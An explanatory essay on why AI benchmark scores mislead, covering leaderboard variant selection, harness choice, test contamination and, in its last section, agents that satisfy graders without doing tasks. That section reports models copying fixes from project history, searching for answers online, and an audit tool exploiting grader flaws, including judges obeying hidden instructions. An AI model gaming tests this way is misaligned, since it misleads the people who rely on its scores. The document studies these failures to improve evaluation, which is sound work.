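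To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
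| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model could get better at conversation without learning any more law or chemistry. The experiment shows that the data helps a great deal on similar prompts, but not whether the model would also have done better with other people's requests.

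### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations and disputed much of the rest. The sharpest disagreement was over the size of the selection effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that its simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another that it gave about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen that variation arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each.

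That figure is plausible. A rating from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the formula for the best of 50 would give a gain of about 14. An 11-point gain means winning only 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, but that is enough to matter in the ranking. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, showed the top ten models on the text leaderboard within about 15 points of one another in early September 2026.

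*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that choosing a variant that really is better does no harm, because benchmarks are meant to help find the best model. It also argues that the error from luck disappears as new votes come in. Both points are correct, but a variant can be better at winning votes without being more useful elsewhere, and a provider that tests 27 variants has a much better chance of finding one like that. This can lead to results like those of Llama 4. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

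LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to everyone, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Yet in the same reply LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that any provider could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts marked by a language model, is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold once someone trains on similar prompts. That possibility, another example of Goodhart's law, weakens the critics' case.

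### Arena's rules since 2025

LMArena changed several rules within months. In a policy published in May 2025, it promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing, most without notice. It also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the winner's rating would be "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena replaced this rule with a "preliminary" tag for every model that a provider had tested anonymously before release.

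Fresh votes reduce the bias only gradually if the operators keep the old ones. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias to about 7 points, and after 24,000 new votes it would be slightly more than 1 point. Discarding the votes from before release would remove the bias at once.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended above all that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. It also called for a limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately. A new rule does address the Llama 4 problem. A provider that wants a rating published before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it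 will release.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. This means Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. These payments are not evidence of bias, but they make the public release of votes more important.

Arena does publish corrections to its own ratings. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new source, found that those voters favoured the answer on the left, and adjusted the ratings to compensate, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It has also added leaderboards that rank agents by what happens in users' sessions, such as whether the agent finished a task. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* reports that these covered more than 10.9 million sessions by November 2026.

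### Testing again and again on the same hidden questions

Unlike Arena, a benchmark with fixed questions can't collect fresh votes. If a developer keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same questions, the adjustments gradually come to fit those questions. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent this. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, withholds the answers but shows entrants their scores, and every score reveals a little about the answers.

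Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits 100 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then takes a majority vote among the 100 sets on each question. After the reversals, the sets average about 51.3% correct, and the majority vote raises this to about 60%. On new questions the entrant would still expect to score 50%, because the guesses are random.

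Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose to release a new score only if it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. Let $e_t$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the hidden questions, $R_{t-1}$ the last error rate released and $\eta$ the smallest improvement that counts. The organiser releases

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [e_t]_\eta & \text{if } e_t < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

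where $[e_t]_\eta$ is $e_t$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 1 point, an entrant whose error rate goes from 30% to 29.5% just sees 30% again. So does one whose error rate rises to 35%, and neither can tell which happened. The entrant with the random guesses would no longer know which sets to reverse.

The proof relies on the Ladder revealing little information. An error rate can't fall below zero, so an entrant can make only about $1/\eta$ improvements of size $\eta$, however many submissions there are. Every reply that doesn't report an improvement repeats the previous one. This limits the number of different sequences of replies an entrant could receive, and Blum and Hardt show that with enough hidden questions the released score is likely to be close to the truth in all of them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the Ladder's error is at most of the order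 of $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, whereas the error on Kaggle's leaderboard can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore multiply the error on Kaggle's leaderboard by ten, but would raise the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting to the hidden answers, and the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from Kaggle's. Honest entrants apparently overfit much less than the theory allows. The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

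The Ladder works only if the organiser controls the answers. When the answers are public, as with MMLU, a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes, and outsiders won't know how many attempts it made before publishing a score.

### Choosing the harness

Developers can also select among harnesses. In the first week of September 2026, four companies published results for new models on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Marie (2026) collected the figures in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*: 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are not a reliable ranking, because they come from separate evaluations run under different conditions, which the companies only partly disclosed.

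Meta's figure came from a "max" reasoning setting that customers could not yet use, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. The benchmark has only 113 tasks, according to the software agency Tenten, so the standard error is about 4 points. The top three models are within 1.7 points of one another, which is too close to rank them even if all the companies had used the same harness. A company that tried ten equally good configurations and published the best score would gain more than 4 points on average, even if the correlation between runs were 0.5.

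Differences are often much larger when two organisations publish figures for the same model. The first three rows of the table come from Marie's comparison of launch announcements. The Muse Spark figures are from *Life After Llama*, and the Gemini figures are from IntuitionLabs, which cites runs by the testing company Vals AI.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
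| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3% (Meta) | 75.4% (Anthropic) |
| Claude Opus 5 | AutomationBench | 26.9% (Anthropic) | 50.3% (Meta) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AutomationBench | 19.6% (Anthropic) | 46.7% (Meta) |
| Muse Spark | Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9% (Artificial Analysis) | 58% (Meta) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.3% (Vals AI) | 89.4% or more (Google) |

The Muse Spark figures differ because Meta used a more intensive reasoning mode than Artificial Analysis did. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the AutomationBench figures differ because of the tools, the time limit, the scoring or the version of the benchmark. Meta's figure for Claude Opus 5 is almost twice Anthropic's own, so companies favoring their own models can't fully explain the differences.

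Some companies describe their methods. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* states that its scores come from single attempts, without a majority vote over several answers, which would usually raise the score. But it takes most of its figures for rival models from the rivals themselves, who may have counted attempts differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says the company will report the higher of a rival's own figure and Meta's reproduction of it. That is generous to rivals, though for coding and agent tasks Meta generally uses their published figures without running its own test. Marie's main complaint is about unequal effort, since the company launching a model can spend weeks tuning its set-up and then compare the result with older figures for everyone else.

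### When the harness is too weak

When an outside test gives a model a lower score than its developer reported, you can't tell from the gap alone whether the developer inflated its score or the tester failed to get the best out of the model, which researchers call under-elicitation. Reiter (2025) describes an outside run in which OpenAI's o1 did much worse on SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI had reported, and accuses the company of gaming the benchmark. He concedes, though, that OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justifiable.

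Better tools can improve results without any change to the model. Marie cites SWE-agent, an early coding harness whose developers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points this way. Some companies now train a model and a harness together. Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.2 and its coding tool, Muse Code, according to an announcement quoted by Willison. A test that runs the model in a different harness may therefore understate how well it performs for Meta's customers.

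No choice of harness is neutral. Giving every model the same harness removes the advantage of private tuning but favours models trained with similar tools. If each developer uses its own harness, the test measures the product people would buy, including the tuning. Arena's coding leaderboard has listed GPT-5.6 Sol with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. Under-elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability, is most dangerous in tests of whether a model can do something harmful, because a low score may only mean that the testers used poor tools.

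### What a developer would have to disclose

A reader can correct for selection if the developer publishes the scores of every version and set-up it tried. Suppose it tested 27 versions on 198 questions, with an average of 70%, a standard deviation of 4 points and a top score of 78%. The variance of the scores is 16. If about 10.6 of that is noise, as the formula for the standard error suggests, only 5.4 comes from differences in ability, so $r$ is about 0.34. The expected ability of the winner is then $70 + 0.34 \times 8$, or a little under 73%. (Shared noise from the choice of questions would make the correction smaller, and the developer would have to release question-level results for anyone to estimate it.)

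If the developer reveals only how many model versions it tested, a reader can still calculate an upper estimate of the gain from luck by assuming that all the versions are equally good. Without the number or the scores, the reader can't correct for luck. To compare the result with another model's, the reader also needs to know the benchmark version, the prompts, the tools, the reasoning effort, the time and token limits, the number of attempts and how the developer chose among them. The developer should confirm that customers can use the same model with the same settings.

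A developer that doesn't want to reveal its failed versions can instead choose a version using one set of questions, test it once on a new set, and publish only the second score. Kaggle similarly bases its final rankings on answers that never counted toward the public leaderboard. The second score will still contain noise, but the noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

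## Test questions in training data and training aimed at the test

Testing a model once on a new set of questions removes the advantage of picking the luckiest version, but only if the model hasn't already seen those questions. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is often accidental. Developers train on text from the public web, where benchmark answers appear in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) points out.

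MMLU includes a question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. If the training data contains an exact copy with its answer, 76, the model can recall the answer without counting. The training data might instead contain a rephrased copy about how many pages someone reads from the top of page 25 to the bottom of page 100. The answer is again 76, but the model still has to match the two problems. A developer could also train the model on thousands of other lists, such as 40, 41, ..., 90. This is ordinary practice, and it may teach the model to count properly or only to handle questions worded like MMLU's.

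The effect of copies on a score is easy to write down. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of the items right unaided, a share $c$ of the items is contaminated, and the model gets a share $m$ of those right. If the contaminated items are no harder than the others, its score is

$$S = (1-c)\,a + c\,m,$$

which is too high by $c(m-a)$. For exact copies $m$ may be close to 1, and for rephrased ones it is probably lower. If 20% of the items are contaminated and the model has memorised them all, a true accuracy of 60% becomes 68%, while a true accuracy of 90% becomes 92%. Weak models gain more, so contamination also makes models look closer together than they are. Practice works differently, because it raises $a$ itself, even on items the model has never seen.

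### The second exam in schools

Education researchers worked on this problem long before AI developers did. When officials judge schools by an exam, teachers prepare pupils for it and scores rise. To find out how much of the rise comes from learning, researchers look at scores on a second exam in the same subject that nobody had a reason to prepare for.

In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large American school district that had switched from one commercial mathematics test to another. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, they scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test. Teachers had apparently stopped preparing pupils for the old test and started preparing them for the new one.

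In 1998, Koretz and Sheila Barron found larger gaps in Kentucky. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state's exam had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, but they had not risen on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for individual schools. In mathematics, the gains on the state exam were roughly four times those on NAEP.

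Texas was the most prominent case because its rising scores had made it a national model. In 2000, Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared the state's exam results with its NAEP results in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Gains in fourth-grade reading were several times larger on the state exam than on NAEP. On NAEP, Texas had improved faster than the country as a whole in only one of three comparisons, fourth-grade mathematics. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour shrank quickly on the state exam but was large and growing slightly on NAEP.

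Only part of such a difference is inflation, because the two exams cover somewhat different material, and a teacher who spends more time on what the state asks for may be doing exactly what the state wants. Koretz distinguishes responses to an exam that produce real learning, such as teaching more hours, from those that produce none, such as cheating. Coaching on the style of the questions can do either, so only results outside the exam can show how much students learned from it.

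### Re-made tests for models

Benjamin Recht and colleagues applied a similar design to image classifiers in 2019. Their re-made ImageNet test, described earlier, lowered every score but hardly changed the order of the models. They also re-made CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new version.

Accuracy fell substantially on the new test sets, but the newest models lost the least. If the drops had come from years of fitting models to one test set, the newest models should have lost the most. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they had followed the original procedure closely. The absolute scores therefore depended on small details of how people had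 chosen the pictures, but the gains carried over to new pictures.

The best-known remade test for language models is GSM1k. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and matched them to the originals in difficulty. In the published version of the study, the largest drop in score from the original problems to the new ones was about 8 percentage points. Several families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and some from Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

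Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to drop further, though this explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Even the overfitted models could solve many new problems. Rankings held up less well than on ImageNet, because a model family that drops by several points can fall behind a rival that doesn't. Both studies are now old. The leading models of 2024 avoided overfitting on one benchmark, but that is weak evidence about models trained since on far more data.

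### Rephrased copies

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by searching it for runs of several words that also appear in a benchmark. This search finds the MMLU counting question but misses the version about pages, because that version shares no such run of words with the benchmark.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they trained it on. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then took samples of the closest matches to each benchmark and had another language model decide whether the two texts were really the same problem. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming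 problems, 78% of the test items had a copy with the same meaning. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first, so it could have missed a good deal. (The count does depend on the judgement of the second model.)

At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic also appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage whose data contained no copies, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last 4.5 points to the copies, which is likely but not certain, because reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning.

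To measure how test questions in training data affect scores, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 20% whether the copies were exact or rephrased, and it rose as much on the half the model had not trained on. When the researchers mixed copies into clean data at a rate based on what they had found in real training data, the gain was still around 15%. Training on texts that were only similar to the test items had no effect, and scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't change.

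So the model did more than memorise answers. What it learned helped with new items from the same benchmark, but not with a different benchmark of the same skill. The worked answers in the training data came mostly from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which may have made the gain larger than copies found on the web would. But if those answers had taught the model to reason better in general, its scores on the related benchmarks should have risen too.

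### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English with about 30 billion parameters. At launch, it averaged 70.1% in English and 79.1% in German, the best scores of any fully open model, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Soon afterwards, outsiders found rephrased questions from the GPQA benchmark in the published training data, in both English and machine-translated German.

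The developers confirmed in a revised report, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, that GPQA test questions had got into the training data. They had meant to train on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks publish practice questions as a separate training set, but GPQA does not. Hugging Face, the site that hosts GPQA, gives its test questions the default label "train", and the program that collected the practice questions relied on that label. Test questions from three other benchmarks got in the same way, but the developers had not used those benchmarks to evaluate the model.

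The scores showed no sign of a problem. During the later part of training, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from about 64 of the 198 questions to 86. The score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points over the same period.

The developers removed GPQA from every model's averages. They also removed a group of benchmarks they had called "held-out", because it included GPQA. That group had shown one of the largest leads at launch, 41.4% in English against 33.1% for Olmo 3. The table shows how the other leads changed, in percentage points. Nemotron 3 Nano is an Nvidia model with the same architecture as Soofi S.

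| Lead of Soofi S over | At launch | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, English average | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Apertus 70B, German average | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, English average | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, German average | 4.2 | 4.6 |

After the revision dropped GPQA and other benchmarks, Soofi S lost nearly half of its English lead over Olmo 3 and two thirds of its English lead over Nemotron, while its German leads hardly changed. GPQA may not account for all of the change, since the other benchmarks were dropped at the same time. Soofi S had led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and nobody can say how much of that lead was real. It still ranks first among the fully open models in both languages.

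The other results also deserve some caution. The rephrased practice questions that the developers meant to use are legitimate, but they prepare the model for standard benchmarks, and competing models may have had less of this practice. Soofi S beats Olmo 3 by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, both older coding tests, but loses by 1.1 on LBPP, a coding benchmark designed with contamination in mind. It also beats Nemotron on both older tests and loses to it by 7.1 points on LBPP. Practice on familiar benchmarks would produce this pattern, though LBPP may simply test different skills. Ellamind, which is a consortium partner and therefore not an independent examiner, says its own unpublished test data confirmed the results.

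The outsiders could find the error only because the consortium had published its data. Most leading developers don't publish theirs, so a similar mistake in their models could go unnoticed.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

With closed models, researchers have to look for contamination in the model's output. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks it had selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company investigated what was wrong with the remaining tasks. It published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

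OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails.

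The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks reviewed, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. The reviewers chose those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

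These faults also make contamination more valuable, since a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. (A human programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too.)

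OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task, trying to get them to reveal details they could know only from training. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. GPT-5.2 reproduced the substance of one fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's number, recited the description and the corrected code. All three had therefore seen at least some of the tasks. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks they had seen or how much this raised their scores, so the published evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that recent gains reflect exposure more than skill.

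OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases. It later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both looked closely only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

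The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the best model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could explain some of those passes, and so could memorized solutions. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI has not named another public benchmark as a replacement and wants experienced developers to write new ones specifically for testing models.

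### Training on the test task

A developer can remove every copy of every test item from its training data and still train its model on many multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this "training on the test task" in 2024. They don't regard it as cheating, and developers have good reasons to train a model on the kind of work people will give it. But the practice distorts comparisons when some models have had more of this training than others.

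One study compared more than 50 openly available models from before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and more than twice that on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and on mathematics problems for GSM8K, and retested them. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared because the older models improved much more. The newer models had presumably already been trained on similar material, so their higher original scores were weak evidence that developers had learned to train models more efficiently.

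This result is also relevant to the dispute over whether models gain new abilities suddenly. After the extra training, much smaller models scored above chance on MMLU, and performance rose more steadily with computation. Some apparent thresholds may therefore mark where models first learned to handle the test's format.

Giving every model the same training on a task before testing it has drawbacks. Evaluators need a suitable training set for every benchmark, and they must be able to train the models, which is often impossible with closed ones. The resulting score measures how good a model could become at the task, but most customers use the model as it is. The extra training also can't undo contamination, because a model that has memorised the test questions keeps its advantage after the other models have trained on different questions.

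### Moritz Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt, who also helped design the Ladder for hidden test sets, uses these results to defend benchmarks in general. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but fixable. He argues that researchers should not expect a score to mean much outside its own test set, but that the ranking of models can be meaningful beyond it.

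ImageNet is his main example. Besides the re-made test, he and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot in 2024, a collection as large as ImageNet but with different classes and much noisier pictures. They trained the best-known classifier designs of the past decade on it from scratch. The accuracies differed from those on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order.

Different benchmarks often rank language models differently. Hardt attributes much of this to differences in how much the models have been trained for each test. In 2025 he, Guanhua Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings agreed much better when every model was first given the same training for each benchmark.

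The formula for contamination shows when the argument works. If two models have seen the same share of the test and remember it equally well, the difference between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = (1-c)(a_A - a_B).$$

When models have memorised equal shares of a test, the gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. Unequal exposure can reverse the order. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the test scores 68%, and beats a model with a true accuracy of 65% that has seen none of it. This probably happened with Soofi S on GPQA. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the gaps are large and the models have had similar training, and least trustworthy for the narrow leads that developers often announce.

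A sound ranking helps a company choose between two models. But the absolute score has to be right for a hospital to know how often the better one will be wrong, or for a safety team to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

### What each safeguard misses

Searching the training data for test questions is the most direct check, but it requires access to the data, and a search for matching words misses rephrased copies. Comparing embeddings catches many of these, but someone still has to decide which matches count. Computing embeddings for trillions of words also takes a lot of computation, so Spiesberger and colleagues covered only 1% of Olmo 3's early training data. After their incident, the developers of Soofi S stopped relying on labels and began comparing their training data directly with the test questions.

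Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, can reveal that it trained on test answers, even without access to the training data. If the model recites a fix, it certainly trained on it. Failure to recite the fix shows little, because the model may still have trained on a rephrased version.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding way to check multiple-choice questions for contamination, which is to show the model only the options. They trained Llama 2 7B on the test questions for 15 MMLU subjects. Its accuracy from the options alone rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Contamination can therefore produce this ability, but models also infer the missing question or notice that one option looks odd, so a correct answer from the options alone is only a reason to look more closely. Cao and colleagues argue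 that memory matters more, since Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3% when they replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions. But unrelated options would also make it harder to infer the question, so that experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Benchmark makers can try to keep their questions out of training data. Some add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find and filter out text containing it, though this doesn't help if someone copies a question without the code. Others publish only a sample. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, released about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. Secrecy makes contamination much less likely, but outsiders can't find faulty items and have to trust whoever holds the questions. Google holds those for *Humanity's First Exam* and also makes some of the models on the leaderboard. Testing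 a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

Regularly replacing test questions reduces the need to keep them secret, because they can be made public once they have been used. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming problems from competitions and records the date of each. Evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends, and early comparisons showed a sharp drop on the newer problems for some models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The comparison needs many problems, since with 100 in each group and an accuracy around 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and only a large drop would stand out. The newer problems may also be harder, and scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

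Like GSM1k, private and renewed tests can miss narrow training, because they use new questions of a familiar type and a model that has practised on that type does well on all of them. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the half of the benchmark that the model had never seen would have looked like a clean private test, yet accuracy rose as much on that half as on the other. The narrow training showed when scores on related benchmarks didn't rise, and comparison with NAEP scores revealed the inflated gains in Kentucky and Texas in the same way.

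## AI agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

A benchmark made of new tasks can still give a false score if the model can interfere with the grading or look up answers during the test. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can often do this because it has tools. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the grader without doing the intended task.

### How an agent benchmark works

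Each item in an agent benchmark has a written task, a working environment and an automatic check. In SWE-bench, the environment is a container, a sealed-off computer system that holds a software project's code. The agent works there until it ends its attempt, and then a grading program runs the project's tests.

The evaluator wants the bug fixed, but the marking program only receives a report that the tests passed. An agent can produce that report by fixing the bug, but it might also find the original programmers' fix in the project's history or change something the tests depend on. In a late 2025 account of cheating in evaluations, NIST points out that the ability to run code opens up many such routes. Models may also have learned to look for them during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high mark.

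NIST counts any unintended solution as cheating, even if no rule forbade it and the model had no reason to think it was wrong. This definition is sensible for judging scores, because an unintended solution makes a score misleading whatever the model believed, but it is a poor test of a model's honesty. Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair, because a model that tries to solve the task as intended can score lower than one that doesn't.

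Cheating can have only a small effect on a benchmark score. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models using web search to find benchmark answers, many of them on Hugging Face, and that blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites what is apparently the same study as finding that agents could locate the answers to only about 3% of the questions. The 15% drop therefore presumably applies only to those questions, which would change the total score by less than half a point.

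### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an auditing tool built to find out how far an agent could get without doing any work. The researchers first reviewed past incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

Several classes of flaw come from not isolating the agent properly. The agent and the grading program may share an environment, so anything the agent changes can affect its score. The grading program may run code the agent supplied or rely on output the agent could have altered. The agent may have permissions it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access, and the answers may be stored where it can read them. The other classes concern the grading itself. A program that looks for certain words will accept a wrong answer that contains them, and a check may test for something easier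 than the task. A language model acting as judge may follow instructions hidden in the answer it is judging.

SWE-bench's grading program runs the tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepts the reported results, so the submitted code can influence them.

BenchJack directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The coding agent maps the places where the grader handles anything the tested model controls, searches them for the eight classes of flaw, and then builds and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. On nine of the ten benchmarks, BenchJack got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, whose tasks have little in common, it found an exploit that worked on part of the set. It found 219 flaws in total. Most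 affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless.

These results show that benchmarks can be exploited, but they are not evidence that any published score is false, even on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for which a perfect exploit exists. BenchJack could study the benchmark's code and was trying to score without doing the tasks, whereas a model in an ordinary test is asked to do a task and may never look for a way around it.

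Some published scores have been false, though. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that it copied the fixes for roughly a quarter of the tasks it solved from the projects' recorded history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score should have been about 61%.

Fixing the benchmarks was harder than finding their flaws. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, only four had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had by then stopped reporting, and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. When the agent and the grading program run in the same process, patching the code can't separate them, so the designers have to rebuild the benchmark.

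The researchers put the four more securely designed benchmarks through three rounds of attack and repair. The exploitable share, which had been near 100% on most of them, fell below 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena, which tests web navigation, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computing, meaning that BenchJack could find no further exploit in either. The repairs addressed BenchJack's own attacks, so a different attacker might still find one.

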